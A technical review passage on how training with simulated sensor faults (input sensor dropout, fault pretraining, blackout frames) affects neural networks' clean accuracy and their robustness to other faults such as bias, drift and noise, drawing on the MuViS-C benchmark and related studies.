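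$$\Bigl(y-p\sum_j w_jx_j\Bigr)^2+p(1-p)\sum_j w_j^2x_j^2$$

Srivastava and colleagues give the same result in matrix form. The second part again penalises large weights and is smallest when the model relies on many inputs rather than a few.

Input sensor dropout zeroes all of a channel's readings together, so the penalty applies to the channel's total contribution, $u_c=\sum_t w_{tc}x_{tc}$, and becomes $p(1-p)\sum_c u_c^2$. If dropout zeroed individual readings instead, the model could reduce the penalty by spreading its weight over many readings from one sensor. With a steady signal over 512 time steps, spreading the weight evenly would make the penalty 512 times smaller but leave the model completely dependent on that sensor.

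Suppose that two sensors both read the true signal $s$ exactly, that $s$ has variance 1, and that the model has to output $s$. Any two weights that sum to 1 give the exact answer on clean data, including 1 and 0, or 5 and −4, where the second sensor cancels most of the first one's contribution. If the readings had small independent errors of equal variance, weights of 5 and −4 would multiply that variance by 41, whereas equal weights would halve it. Srivastava and colleagues describe a similar problem inside networks, where units correct each other's mistakes in ways that work only on the training data.

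With zeroing, the best weights for the two sensors are equal. The expected loss is $(1-2pw)^2+2p(1-p)w^2$, which is smallest at $w=1/(1+p)$. For $p=0.8$, each weight is 0.556. The table shows the resulting squared errors.

| Weights | Both sensors working | Sensor 1 at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.556 and 0.556 (best for $p=0.8$) | 0.012 | 0.198 |
| 0.667 and 0.667 (best for $p=0.5$) | 0.111 | 0.111 |

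Going from weights of 1 and 0 to equal weights of 0.5 removes three quarters of the error from a dead first sensor without increasing the error on clean data. Further protection does increase the clean error, because training raises both weights to make up for readings that are sometimes missing, and the model then overshoots when both are present. In the last row, the error is the same whether or not a sensor is dead, so relative degradation has its ideal value of 1 even though the clean error has risen.

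How much zeroing can achieve depends on how much the sensors duplicate each other. For normalised channels, the best weights under zeroing are those of an ordinary regression with every correlation between two channels multiplied by $p$, so zeroing doesn't change the best weights if the channels are uncorrelated. For example, if the answer is the sum of two independent readings, the best weights are 1 and 1 with or without zeroing. Clean accuracy stays perfect, but a dead sensor still causes a squared error of 1 because no other channel holds the lost information.

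Many real sensor sets contain some duplication. *Co-Learning for Missing Arbitrary Modalities in Multi-modal Classification* (2026) reports a case with 19 sensors where performance stayed mostly unchanged until five were missing.

Bacciu and Crecchi rescale the weights after training, multiplying them by $p$ as in ordinary dropout. In the example with two identical sensors and $p=0.8$, this reduces each weight from 0.556 to 0.444. The clean error is still 0.012, because the estimate is now too low by as much as it was too high before. With one sensor at zero, however, the error rises from 0.198 to 0.309. Mena and colleagues do not rescale, which is the better choice in this linear case.

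### From linear models to deep networks

The penalty becomes more selective when a model predicts the probability of a class. For logistic regression, the standard linear model for this task, Wager and colleagues approximate the dropout penalty on an input as proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)\,x_j^2w_j^2$, where $\pi$ is the predicted probability. An input that is usually zero can therefore keep a large weight if the predictions are confident when it is active. They simulated 50 useful inputs, each active 4 per cent of the time, alongside 1,000 useless inputs that were always active. With 75 training examples, dropout correctly classified 73 per cent of the test cases with an active useful input, compared with 66 per cent for a ridge penalty. Over all test cases, the gap was smaller, with dropout at 55 per cent and the ridge penalty at 53 per cent.

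Some proofs also show that zeroing can help on clean data. Wager, Fithian and colleagues showed that dropout improves a theoretical bound on a text classifier's error on new documents. Their proof assumes long documents whose words follow a particular random model. Under these assumptions, a classifier that does reasonably well after losing many of the words does very well with all of them. A wristband with six channels fits these assumptions poorly, since one channel may carry most of the information. *Machine Learning's Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (2020) links dropout to robustness more directly, by proving that dropout training provides performance guarantees for data that differ from the training data by random multiplying factors.

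In deep networks, the expected loss explains only part of the effect. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, experimentally separated two ways that dropout regularises. It changes the expected loss, as in the calculations above, and it makes each weight update noisier, which has its own regularising effect. Two procedures with the same expected loss can therefore produce different networks. This could contribute to the differences that Bacciu and Crecchi found between DropIn and stored copies, although their experiment cannot confirm it.

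### What happened to clean accuracy in practice

MuViS-C provides a test of this. Brandt and colleagues trained three versions of TST for robustness, one each with input sensor dropout, adversarial training and fault pretraining. In fault pretraining, most of the network first learns to restore channels corrupted by zeros, offsets or noise. The researchers then freeze that part and train only the output stage on the actual task. The table shows the error on clean test data in each dataset's own units, ordered from the smallest training set to the largest.

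| Dataset | Training windows | Ordinary TST | Sensor dropout | Adversarial training | Fault pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre temperature | 1,384 | 3.789 | 4.654 | 3.455 | 4.283 |
| Beijing PM10 | 11,918 | 97.3 | 95.7 | 94.7 | 108.1 |
| Beijing PM2.5 | 11,918 | 63.6 | 67.3 | 61.9 | 62.4 |
| Race car, Targa 2013 | 33,520 | 0.078 | 0.107 | 0.136 | 0.107 |
| Race car, Targa 2014 | 46,739 | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.138 | 0.108 |
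| Heart rate | 51,757 | 6.89 | 12.05 | 13.07 | 15.47 |
| Race car, Monterey 2013 | 120,777 | 0.112 | 0.156 | 0.207 | 0.148 |
| Battery charge | 199,827 | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| Chemical plant | 240,500 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.061 |
| *Normalised score* | | 1.329 | 1.687 | 1.764 | 1.601 |

Brandt and colleagues calculate the normalised score by dividing each error by the lowest clean error that any of their nine models reached on that dataset, then taking the geometric mean. All three methods made the score worse: sensor dropout by 27 per cent, adversarial training by 33 per cent and fault pretraining by 20 per cent.

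Clean error fell in six of the 27 cases, which the averages do not show. Five of the six are on the three smallest datasets, as the theory of overfitting would predict. The evidence is weak, however, because four of the improvements are below 3 per cent, well within the uncertainty of the test, and the researchers trained each network only once. The two larger improvements are a 9 per cent reduction from adversarial training on tyre temperature and a reduction of roughly 30 per cent from fault pretraining on battery charge. The battery dataset is among the largest, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain its improvement. Sensor dropout and fault pretraining both increased clean error on tyre temperature, the smallest dataset.

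In the heart-rate results, sensor dropout raised the error on clean data from 6.9 to 12.1 beats per minute, and fault pretraining more than doubled it. The wristband measures blood volume, skin conductance, temperature and acceleration, and the pulse is probably hard to estimate without the blood-volume signal. If the program draws every set of channels with equal probability, that signal is missing from about half the training windows.

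The rarity of complete inputs in training cannot fully explain such losses, though Mena and colleagues suspect it is the cause. Complete windows are far rarer with the race cars' 22 channels than with the wristband's six, yet clean error rose by only 30 to 40 per cent on the race-car data, compared with 75 per cent on heart rate. A random half of 22 channels probably still contains most of the needed information.

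Some of the lost accuracy may come from choices that an engineer could change. Brandt and colleagues kept the network sizes they had tuned for ordinary training. For dropout on hidden units, Srivastava and colleagues recommend enlarging a layer of $n$ units to at least $n/p$, where $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit. When they kept only a tenth of the hidden units, larger layers reduced the error on handwritten digits from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent. A network that must handle many combinations of missing channels may also need more capacity. In adversarial training, clean error cancelled out of the tuning objective, so the search could choose disturbances that lowered clean accuracy. Fault pretraining froze most of the network before any training on labelled data, which may have reduced accuracy regardless of the simulated faults.

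Milder dropout tends to reduce performance on complete inputs by less. *AffectVerse* (2026) describes a model that recognises emotions from sound and video, trained with whole inputs missing at random. Without dropout, its performance fell by 5.12 per cent when inputs were missing. Dropping inputs with probability 0.15 reduced this gap by 63 per cent but lowered performance on complete inputs by 0.57 per cent. A probability of 0.30 shrank the gap to 0.66 per cent but lowered performance on complete inputs by 1.95 per cent. Clean error also rises in the linear model with two identical sensors, becoming almost five times as large when the dropout probability increases from 0.15 to 0.30.

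*Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) reports that training with sensor dropout caused no measurable loss of performance on clean data for a detector with eight channels. With four channels missing, dropout raised the detector's AUC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) from 0.741 to 0.982. With all eight present, the detector scored 1.000 with or without dropout, but this task was so easy that the test could hardly have revealed a loss.

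Whether sensor dropout lowers the average error over time depends on how often a sensor is missing. On heart rate, sensor dropout in MuViS-C reduced the average error with one channel set to its mean from 15.1 to 13.2 beats per minute. Relative degradation fell by half, from 2.2 to 1.1, but mostly because the clean error had risen. The break-even point is about 73 per cent, meaning that a channel must be missing more than that share of the time for the network with sensor dropout to have a lower average error than the ordinary one. On tyre temperature, the error with a missing channel fell from 9.03 to 4.62, and the break-even point is about 16 per cent. Both break-even points assume that every channel is equally likely to fail and that the software always detects the failure and substitutes the mean.

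## Why protection against one sensor fault may fail against another

Fault augmentation minimises the average loss over the windows that the training program can produce. If the program only zeroes channels, the errors that a biased thermometer would cause do not affect this average or the weight updates. Two networks that give the same outputs for every clean or zeroed window have the same loss, even if one copes well with a bias and the other fails completely. Which one the optimiser finds depends on the network's design, its random initial weights and the order of the examples. Protection may still carry over to a fault outside the training data, but minimising the loss does not ensure it.

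### Different rules with the same loss

Unlike a linear model, a non-linear network can treat healthy, dead and biased readings differently. Suppose again that two sensors both read the true signal $s$ exactly, and that the program zeroes one of them at a time. The network could learn to use sensor 1 and switch to sensor 2 only when sensor 1 reads exactly zero. It could also learn to average the nonzero readings. Both rules give the exact answer on clean and zeroed inputs, so both have zero loss.

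If sensor 1 has a bias of 1, switching gives $s+1$ and averaging gives $s+0.5$, so their squared errors are 1 and 0.25. If the bias is on sensor 2 instead, switching has no error, because it ignores sensor 2 while sensor 1 works, and averaging again has a squared error of 0.25. The mean squared error over the two cases is 0.5 for switching, twice that for averaging.

Some rules with the same loss are far worse. In the linear model, zeroing ruled out weights of 5 and −4, because the estimate would be very wrong with either sensor dead. A non-linear network can use these weights when neither sensor reads zero, and rely on one sensor when the other reads zero. This rule is called cancelling. The table shows the squared errors.

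| Rule | Either sensor at zero | Bias of 1 on sensor 1 | Bias of 1 on sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Averaging | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cancelling | 0 | 25 | 16 |

The small random errors in real sensors break the tie. If both sensors have independent errors of variance $v$, the squared error on clean inputs is $v$ for switching, $v/2$ for averaging and $41v$ for cancelling. Training then favours averaging, though only weakly if the sensors are accurate.

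Training on zeroed channels may not protect against a bias when one sensor is more precise than the other. For the two thermometers on a motor, the best weights on clean data were 0.9 for the more precise one and 0.1 for the other. A network that can detect a zeroed channel should keep those weights while both thermometers report, and use only the working one when the other reads zero. A bias on the more precise thermometer then does as much harm as it would without fault augmentation.

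The same reasoning applies to larger networks. If the only simulated fault is a zeroed channel, every training window without a zeroed channel is healthy, so the best output for it is the same as under clean training. A network that perfectly distinguishes windows with a zeroed channel from those without one loses no clean accuracy, but it also gains no protection against a bias fault. Protection can carry over to other faults only if what the network learns from zeroed windows also changes how it handles windows without a zeroed channel.

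### Spreading reliance and recognising a signature

A network can keep working when a channel is zeroed if it never depends heavily on any one sensor, or if it detects the zeros and changes its behaviour. Spreading reliance across sensors can help against many faults, because a wrong reading does less harm when the network gives it little weight. Detecting zeros helps only with faults that produce them, so a network that relies on this method will treat a thermometer that is stuck at 3 or reads one degree too high as if it were working correctly.

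In the linear model, training can only spread weight across the sensors. If the two identical sensors have weights of 1 and 0, a bias of 1 on sensor 1 causes a squared error of 1. Training that keeps each reading with probability 0.8 changes both weights to 0.556 and reduces that error to 0.32, even though the training included no simulated bias.

Dropout can increase the harm from other faults when the network was already using its sensors evenly. If clean training had already given both sensors a weight of 0.5, a bias of 1 on one sensor would have produced a squared error of only 0.25. Zeroing readings during training raises the weights above 0.5, which amplifies any errors in the readings that remain. When each reading survives with probability 0.5, the weights rise to 0.667 and the squared error under the same bias rises to 0.56. Random noise with a variance of 1 on one sensor has the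 same effect.

A deep network need not fit either description neatly. TST, the attention-based network in MuViS-C, first turns the readings at each time step $t$ into a vector:

$$h_t=b+\sum_{c=1}^{C}x_{tc}\,w_c$$

Here $x_{tc}$ is the reading of channel $c$, and the vectors $w_c$ and $b$ are learned. If channel $c$ is zero, its term disappears from the sum without any detection step, and the later layers learn to work without it. If the channel is stuck at 3, the sum contains $3w_c$ at every step. A bias of 3 adds $3w_c$ to the term from the true signal, and noise adds a different multiple of $w_c$ at each step. Training with missing terms does not expose the later layers to wrong ones, so experiments are needed to show whether the network can handle these other faults.

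### Input sensor dropout, fault by fault

In MuViS-C, Brandt and colleagues tested TST with and without input sensor dropout on the same ten fault types. The two relative degradation columns in the table below show their results as geometric means over nine datasets. The hard-fault row covers severities from 0.05 to 1, so the bottom row separately shows results for a zeroed channel, the fault that dropout simulates.

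The remaining columns are calculated from the published averages. Dropout raised the clean error by 27 per cent, which lowers relative degradation even if dropout gives no protection. Suppose a fault adds the same squared error to both networks. If $r$ is the ordinary network's relative degradation and $c=1.27$ is the ratio of the clean errors, the network with dropout should have a relative degradation of $\sqrt{r^2+c^2-1}\,/\,c$. A lower measured value suggests that dropout does protect against the fault. The estimate is rough because it treats averages over severities and datasets as single errors.

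| Fault type | Ordinary TST | With dropout | Expected without protection | Change in absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft trimming | 1.092 | 1.017 | 1.06 | +18% |
| Hard trimming | 1.190 | 1.020 | 1.12 | +9% |
| Outliers | 1.344 | 1.368 | 1.22 | +29% |
| Time-varying scaling | 1.400 | 1.319 | 1.26 | +20% |
| Scaling | 1.671 | 1.484 | 1.45 | +13% |
| Non-linear drift | 1.675 | 1.440 | 1.46 | +9% |
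| Linear drift | 1.836 | 1.531 | 1.57 | +6% |
| Noise | 1.839 | 1.890 | 1.57 | +30% |
| Bias | 2.275 | 1.750 | 1.90 | −2% |
| Hard fault | 2.526 | 1.725 | 2.08 | −13% |
| *Mean replacement* | 1.718 | 1.034 | 1.49 | −24% |

Dropout worked very well against the fault it simulates. When one channel was replaced by its mean, the error rose by an average of 3 per cent with dropout and 72 per cent without it. The network with dropout also had the smallest relative increase in error of all nine models on every dataset.

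Some of this protection extended to hard faults at other values, where relative degradation fell from 2.526 to 1.725 and absolute error also fell. The trimming results were also better than the expected values, but hard trimming at full severity sets the whole channel to zero, so it partly duplicates the training fault.

For bias, the higher clean error alone would produce nearly three quarters of the fall from 2.275 to 1.750, so the fall overstates the carry-over. The absolute error fell by only 2 per cent. The two drift rows are close to the values expected without protection, and both scaling rows are slightly above theirs.

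Protection fails most clearly against noise. With dropout, relative degradation under noise rose slightly, from 1.839 to 1.890, despite the higher clean error. The absolute error under noise, normalised by the best model on each dataset as the clean errors were, rose from 1.545 to 2.016. Relative degradation is worst under hard faults for the ordinary TST and under noise for the version with dropout. One possible reason is the amplification in the linear example, but this is a guess because Brandt and colleagues did not examine the networks' internal weighting.

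Whether dropout helps depends on how error is measured. In the main test, it reduced relative degradation for eight of the ten fault types but increased absolute error for all except hard faults and bias. Someone who already accepts the higher clean error, perhaps because sensors often go missing, may care about relative degradation. Absolute error matters more for choosing between the two networks because it measures how wrong the estimates are.

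The contrast between faults is especially clear in the battery data. With one channel held at its mean, dropout cut relative degradation from 3.7 to 1.2 and roughly halved the error. Over the ten fault types in the main test, however, dropout raised relative degradation from 3.8 to 4.1 and the average error by 64 per cent. The ordinary network was better than a constant prediction for every fault and channel up to a severity of 0.40, but the network with dropout was better only up to 0.15. On tyre temperature and the race-car data, dropout raised this limit.

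Brandt and colleagues used a single training seed and computed their confidence intervals by resampling the test data, so the intervals do not show how much results would vary between training runs. The small increase in relative degradation under noise could easily be chance. The gain on mean replacement is far larger and appears on all nine datasets, so it is unlikely to be chance. In the ranking tests, the network with dropout ranks significantly above the ordinary TST for mean replacement, but its advantage across all ten fault types is not significant.

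Windmann and colleagues found that whether protection carries over to other faults can depend on the random seed used in training. They trained forecasting models on seven fault families and tested them on eight different ones, repeating the training with three seeds. On road traffic data, fault augmentation reduced degradation with all three seeds. On Beijing air pollution data and wind turbine power data, it reduced degradation with some seeds and increased it with others.

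### Noise and frozen cameras

Under other conditions, training on missing channels has protected a network against noise. Shekar and colleagues saw this earlier with vehicle data, and *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* reports a much larger effect for its eight-channel detector of earthquakes and machine vibration. Its training used sensor dropout, which zeroed each channel with a probability of 20 per cent, and added no noise. In a test with noise about three times as powerful as the signal, the detector's AUC was 0.899 with sensor dropout and 0.603 without it.

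The paper's explanation is that dropout prevents the detector from relying on any single channel, so noise is less likely to dominate the result. That explanation cannot be sufficient on its own. Two convolutional networks trained with the same dropout handled four missing channels just as well, scoring 0.986 and 0.993 compared with the detector's 0.982, but under the same noise they scored 0.512 and 0.502, which is close to guessing. A small attention-based network scored 0.698 under that noise. If these networks had all learned to spread their reliance across channels, that was enough for missing channels but not for noise. The paper has no noise results for the convolutional networks without dropout, so it is unclear whether dropout helped them against noise.

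The noise test may also be easier than it looks. The program scales the noise to the power of each window, so a window containing an earthquake stays louder than a quiet one, even when noise hides the shape of the signal. A detector that relies on loudness could still do well. In the field, background noise does not grow with the earthquake, so a weak earthquake would not stand out this way.

Protection also carried over partially from one fault to another in a study of robots. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) used π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The simulated robot arm had one camera watching the scene and another on its wrist. During training, they replaced one camera's image with a black frame in 20 per cent of the examples. They then tested the model with a camera frozen on the image from the moment the fault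 began. This is the visual equivalent of a stuck sensor, but the stuck value is a realistic image of an earlier moment.

With the scene camera frozen from the start, the model without blackout training completed 2.7 per cent of its tasks, and blackout training raised this to 53 per cent. With the wrist camera frozen, success rose from 0 to 30 per cent. Both improved rates are well below the roughly 95 per cent that the model achieved with working cameras, but blackout training still gave a great deal of protection against a fault that looks nothing like a black frame.

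After blackout training, the model gave more weight to the working camera. To test whether this shift caused the protection, Suh and colleagues took a model without blackout training and adjusted its internal attention to match the trained one. Its success rate with a black scene camera rose only from 22.0 to 26.7 per cent, compared with 94.7 per cent for the model with blackout training. The shift in attention therefore explains at most a small part of the protection, at least for black frames. Suh and colleagues did not report the same test for frozen frames.

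New problems can also go unnoticed if only success rates are measured. When the robot had no information about the position of its own arm, training on black wrist images reduced one kind of harm under a frozen wrist camera but not another. The robot's joints exceeded their speed limits in 0.4 per cent of time steps, down from 2.9 per cent, but the time it spent touching objects other than its target rose from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent.

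### *From Faults to Features*

*From Faults to Features* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of training on one fault with training on several. A common way to pretrain a network, before it learns its actual task, is to replace parts of the sensor data with zeros and have the network fill them in. Real sensors more often fail with offsets or noise, and the researchers suspected that this pretraining would leave a network unprepared for those faults. They therefore added offsets and noise to the pretraining. MuViS-C later tested this method under the name fault pretraining.

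The program divides each batch of windows into three equal parts and gives each part a different kind of corruption, called a mask. The mean mask applies mean replacement, the bias mask adds an offset drawn separately for each channel and window, and the noise mask adds a new random number to each reading it corrupts. In the main experiment, the masks corrupt 10 per cent of the readings, in stretches that average 20 time steps. The windows are also 20 steps long, so the program typically corrupts about one of the 11 channels for most or all of the window.

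The network then has to reconstruct the original readings. If $X_{b,t,c}$ is the original reading in window $b$ at time step $t$ on channel $c$, and $\hat X_{b,t,c}$ is the network's reconstruction, the loss is

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{(b,t,c)\in M_i}\bigl(X_{b,t,c}-\hat X_{b,t,c}\bigr)^2$$

where $M_i$ is the set of corrupted positions under mask $i$ and $|M_i|$ is their number. Healthy readings do not count towards the loss, so the network gains nothing by copying them. It has to use them to infer the corrupted ones. To repair a brake signal, for example, it can learn how braking goes together with deceleration. With a bias or noise mask, the corrupted channel still contains part of the true signal, and the network can learn to subtract the error instead of rebuilding the channel from nothing.

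The researchers then freeze the pretrained part and train the output stage on clean data alone, so any protection has to come from the frozen part.

The task was to estimate a racing car's sideways velocity from signals such as steering angle, engine speed, braking and acceleration. All the data came from a 1963 Corvette. The researchers trained the networks on recordings from one track and tested them on another recording from that track and on recordings from a second track. They compared pretraining with all three masks, pretraining with the mean mask alone, and no pretraining. The table shows the faults on the scale of normalised readings.

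| Fault | Pretraining with all three masks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Mean replacement | zeros | zeros |
| Bias | random offset between −3 and 3 | offset of 1 |
| Noise | standard deviation of 1 | standard deviation of 0.4 |
| Scaling | none | signal doubled |

Pretraining on mean replacement alone, which simulates a missing sensor, gave the best protection against that fault. But on the unfamiliar track, it left the network more vulnerable to bias, where a sensor gives wrong readings, than a network with no pretraining. The network pretrained with all three masks was the most robust to bias and performed similarly on both tracks. Pretraining improved robustness to noise only slightly.

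Pretraining with all three masks also helped against scaling, which none of the masks simulates. Brandt and colleagues had expected some such protection because they assumed that an offset is a good substitute for drift or scaling within a short window. They report similar improvements for the other fault types in their list. With no faults, the network pretrained with three masks did better on the familiar track than the network without pretraining, and equally well on the new track.

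To find out which mask was responsible, they pretrained networks with each mask alone, with each pair and with all three. Networks pretrained with the bias mask were more robust to both bias and scaling, and their errors under these faults varied less from case to case. Using all three masks gave the second-lowest error without faults and good protection overall, but not the best protection against every fault. The gain against scaling therefore came mainly from the bias mask, and simulating more kinds of fault was not enough without it.

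Across ten random seeds, the three-mask network gave consistent results, but the mean-only network's performance varied markedly on faults it had not trained on. This is consistent with the two-sensor example. When a rule that copes with bias and one that fails have the same training loss, the random start partly determines which rule the network learns. The poor result under bias on the unfamiliar track may therefore partly reflect an unlucky seed. Even so, a network that is robust only with some seeds needs testing against the fault left out of training each time it is retrained.

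The main experiments do not include a network trained directly on sideways velocity with the same three simulated faults, so they show that adding bias and noise to the pretraining helps, but not whether ordinary fault augmentation would have worked as well. The network without pretraining also had much less training overall.

### On the track and on other data

Brandt and colleagues also tested the method in a modified Lexus LC 500 that drove itself around a skidpad, a large paved area for testing cars at the limit of grip. The network estimated the sideslip angle, which is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves:

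$$\beta=\arctan\left(\frac{v_y}{v_x}\right)$$

Here $v_y$ is the car's sideways velocity and $v_x$ its forward velocity. The steering and speed controller used the estimate, so a wrong estimate changed the car's motion and, through it, later sensor readings. As the car drove, the researchers corrupted one wheel-speed sensor at a time with heavy noise, a bias or mean replacement.

The first run with the network that had no pretraining ended after a few seconds, when the safety driver had to take over. In the second run, the network's estimates fluctuated under noise and were far off under bias, and the car crossed the virtual track limits. Replacing a sensor's reading with its average (mean replacement) hardly affected the network, so an engineer who had tested only this fault would have considered it safe. With the pretrained network, the car stayed stable under all three faults.

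The pretrained network failed in one case, when the researchers corrupted the forward-velocity sensor and the car became unstable with this network too. The network without pretraining, which was running at the same time but not controlling the car, produced even worse estimates. Forward velocity is the denominator in the formula for the sideslip angle, and the other sensors may not have provided enough information to replace it. All three faults in the trial were also in the pretraining, so the trial tested whether the protection still works in a real car but not whether it extends to new faults.

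Brandt and colleagues later examined carry-over more broadly when they included the method in MuViS-C. Compared with the ordinary TST, fault pretraining lowered relative degradation for all ten fault types, although clean error was higher. Measured by absolute error, the results were more uneven:

| Fault type | In pretraining? | Change in absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard fault | only at the channel mean | −31% |
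| Bias | yes | −28% |
| Linear drift | no | −21% |
| Non-linear drift | no | −17% |
| Noise | yes | about 0 |
| Scaling | no | +1% |
| Outliers | no | +1% |
| Time-varying scaling | no | +4% |
| Hard trimming | no | +9% |
| Soft trimming | no | +18% |

The pretraining protected against both kinds of drift, even though it never simulated them. Under noise, which it did simulate, the average error was no lower than the ordinary network's. The benefit against scaling was smaller than in the racing-car study. Relative degradation improved from 1.671 to 1.405, but absolute error did not improve.

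The effect differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On the recordings from Monterey, the track where the method was developed, the average error under faults fell from 0.21 to 0.18 metres per second. On heart rate, it rose from 12.5 to 23.5 beats per minute, slightly worse than always predicting the average pulse. Much of that increase also occurred on clean data.

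## What decides whether protection carries over

In MuViS-C, fault pretraining reduced the error under drift, which it had never simulated, while input sensor dropout gave no protection against noise. One explanation is that drift resembles the offsets used in pretraining, whereas noise looks nothing like the dead channels that dropout simulates. If similarity determines whether protection carries over, an engineer could predict which faults a training set covers by comparing them with the simulated faults, without testing each one. That would require a measure of similarity and evidence that the measure predicts errors.

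### Comparing the readings

The simplest measure compares the changes that two faults make to the readings. Suppose a fault adds $d_t$ to the reading at step $t$. The constant offset that comes closest to it is the average change, $\bar d$, and this offset reproduces a share

$$\rho=\frac{\bar d^{\,2}}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t d_t^2}$$

of the fault's mean square. For a bias, $\rho$ is 1. A linear drift from 0 to $a$ has an average of $a/2$ and a mean square of $a^2/3$, so $\rho$ is 0.75. For the non-linear drift in MuViS-C it is 0.56. Random noise averages out, which leaves about $1/T$, or 0.002 in a window of 512 steps.

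The gains from fault pretraining in MuViS-C followed the same order, with the largest for bias, smaller ones for linear drift and the smallest for non-linear drift. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the drifts also do less damage than a bias, which leaves less error for pretraining to remove.

Whether training on offsets protects against scaling depends on the signal. Scaling adds a multiple of $x_t$ to each reading, so $\rho$ is the squared average of the readings divided by their mean square. If a tyre temperature stays well above its training average for a whole short window, $\rho$ is near 1, and scaling is almost the same as an offset, so a network that can handle offsets should need little extra protection. If a blood-volume signal swings around its average many times per window, $\rho$ is near 0. This may be why training on offsets protected against scaling in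 the racing-car study, whose windows had 20 steps, but not on average across the varied tasks of MuViS-C.

The same arithmetic applies to input sensor dropout. Zeroing a normalised channel adds $-x_t$ to its reading, and sticking it at the value $v$ adds $v-x_t$, which is the same change plus an offset of $v$. A channel stuck near its average is therefore almost the same as the fault used in training, while one stuck three standard deviations away has a large offset that dropout never simulates.

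Similarity of this kind cannot be the whole explanation, because fault pretraining simulated noise and the average error under noise still did not fall. Comparing raw readings also ignores how the network processes them. Changes that look different on a plot may have the same effect on the network's internal calculations, and vice versa.

### A distance measured inside the network

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) measured similarity inside a trained network. They worked on image recognition, where researchers train networks on altered pictures and then test them on corruptions such as blur, noise or simulated fog. As with sensors, the question is whether training on one alteration helps with another.

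Their measure starts from a network trained without the alterations under study. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the list of values in its last hidden layer for image $x$. An alteration $t$, such as a particular blur, then has the description

$$f(t)=\mathbb E_x\bigl[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\bigr]$$

which is the average shift that it causes in those values. Two alterations are similar if they shift the values in similar ways, even if they change quite different pixels. To compare a training method with a test corruption, Mintun and colleagues draw many alterations $a$ from the method and take the closest one:

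$$d=\min_a\bigl\lVert f(a)-\bar f_c\bigr\rVert$$

Here $\bar f_c$ is the average description of the corruption, and $d$ is the minimal sample distance. In the main experiment, $d$ was the smallest distance found among 100,000 sampled alterations.

Mintun and colleagues took the minimum because of a small experiment. They trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixels over the image, and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in training was almost zero. The distance between the averages of the training and test distributions grew steadily as that share fell, so it would have wrongly predicted a gradual rise in error. They think a small share of relevant images was enough because networks can memorise rare examples.

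The main experiment used nine simple alterations, five geometric and four affecting colour. A separate network was trained on each of the $2^9=512$ possible subsets, then tested on 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that both ranked the 512 networks identically. For example, networks trained with sideways shifts did better on motion blur, because several shifted copies of an image laid over each other look like a blur. The shifts did not bring the training images closer to impulse noise.

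Even with a correlation of 0.6, the distance would rank many networks in the wrong order, and it predicted the error poorly for changes in brightness. The 512 training methods are also less varied than they might appear, since they all draw on the same nine alterations. An engineer could still adapt the method to sensors by feeding healthy and faulty windows to a network trained on clean data and recording the shift in its last hidden layer. This would have to be done separately for each channel, because the same offset may affect the network quite differently on a thermometer than on an accelerometer.

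### Corruptions chosen to be unlike the training data

If similarity matters, methods that do well on a standard set of corruptions should lose much of their advantage on corruptions chosen to be different. Mintun and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to the standard set, ImageNet-C. They adjusted the severities so that an ordinary network had about the same error rate on both sets, 58.1 per cent on the standard set and 57.7 per cent on the new one. The table shows how many percentage points each training method took off those error rates.

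| Training method | What it does to the images | Reduction, standard set | Reduction, new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | applies a learned selection of simple alterations | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | changes textures by transferring a style | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | adds noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | combines several simple alterations | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise training | adds noise learned to be harmful | 9.3 | 3.8 |
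| DeepAugment | alters a network's internal version of the image | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | both of the above | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method lost part of its benefit, and Patch Gaussian lost most of its benefit. Of five strong networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation, three had lower errors on the new corruptions and the other two had errors at most 1.1 percentage points higher, so the new corruptions were not simply harder for good networks.

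The results for the ten new corruptions suggest that adversarial noise training has a narrower benefit than Rusak and colleagues claimed in 2020, when they presented it as a simple defence against diverse image corruptions. Such broad protection would contradict the similarity account, since the method trains only on noise. Compared with the ordinary network, the error fell on four of the new corruptions and rose on six. The largest fall, from 68.6 to 35.8 per cent, was on a corruption that is itself a form of noise. Without it, the average reduction would be 0.6 percentage points instead of 3.8. The small increases may have another cause, because Mintun and colleagues used a ready-made network with different training settings.

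That noise corruption also exposes a weakness in the distance measure. Every training method reduced the error on it, although its distance from the standard set would have led someone using the measure alone to expect no protection. Mintun and colleagues suspect that the measure did not capture its resemblance to impulse noise, perhaps because one produces dark pixels and the other bright ones.

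Broad methods such as AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half of their benefit on the new set of corruptions. A method that produces many kinds of alteration is more likely to produce one that resembles an unforeseen corruption. Adding unrelated alterations also did little harm, as long as a relevant one was present. For sensors, this suggests simulating a few very different faults rather than many variants of one.

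All of these corruptions were artificial. Earlier studies by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Taori and colleagues reached conflicting conclusions about whether protection against artificial corruptions extends to naturally degraded pictures. Mintun and colleagues suggest that similarity could explain the conflict, because the two studies used different pictures and different artificial corruptions, but they did not test this. The same question applies to simulated sensor faults, since a recorded fault may differ greatly from every simulated fault used in training.

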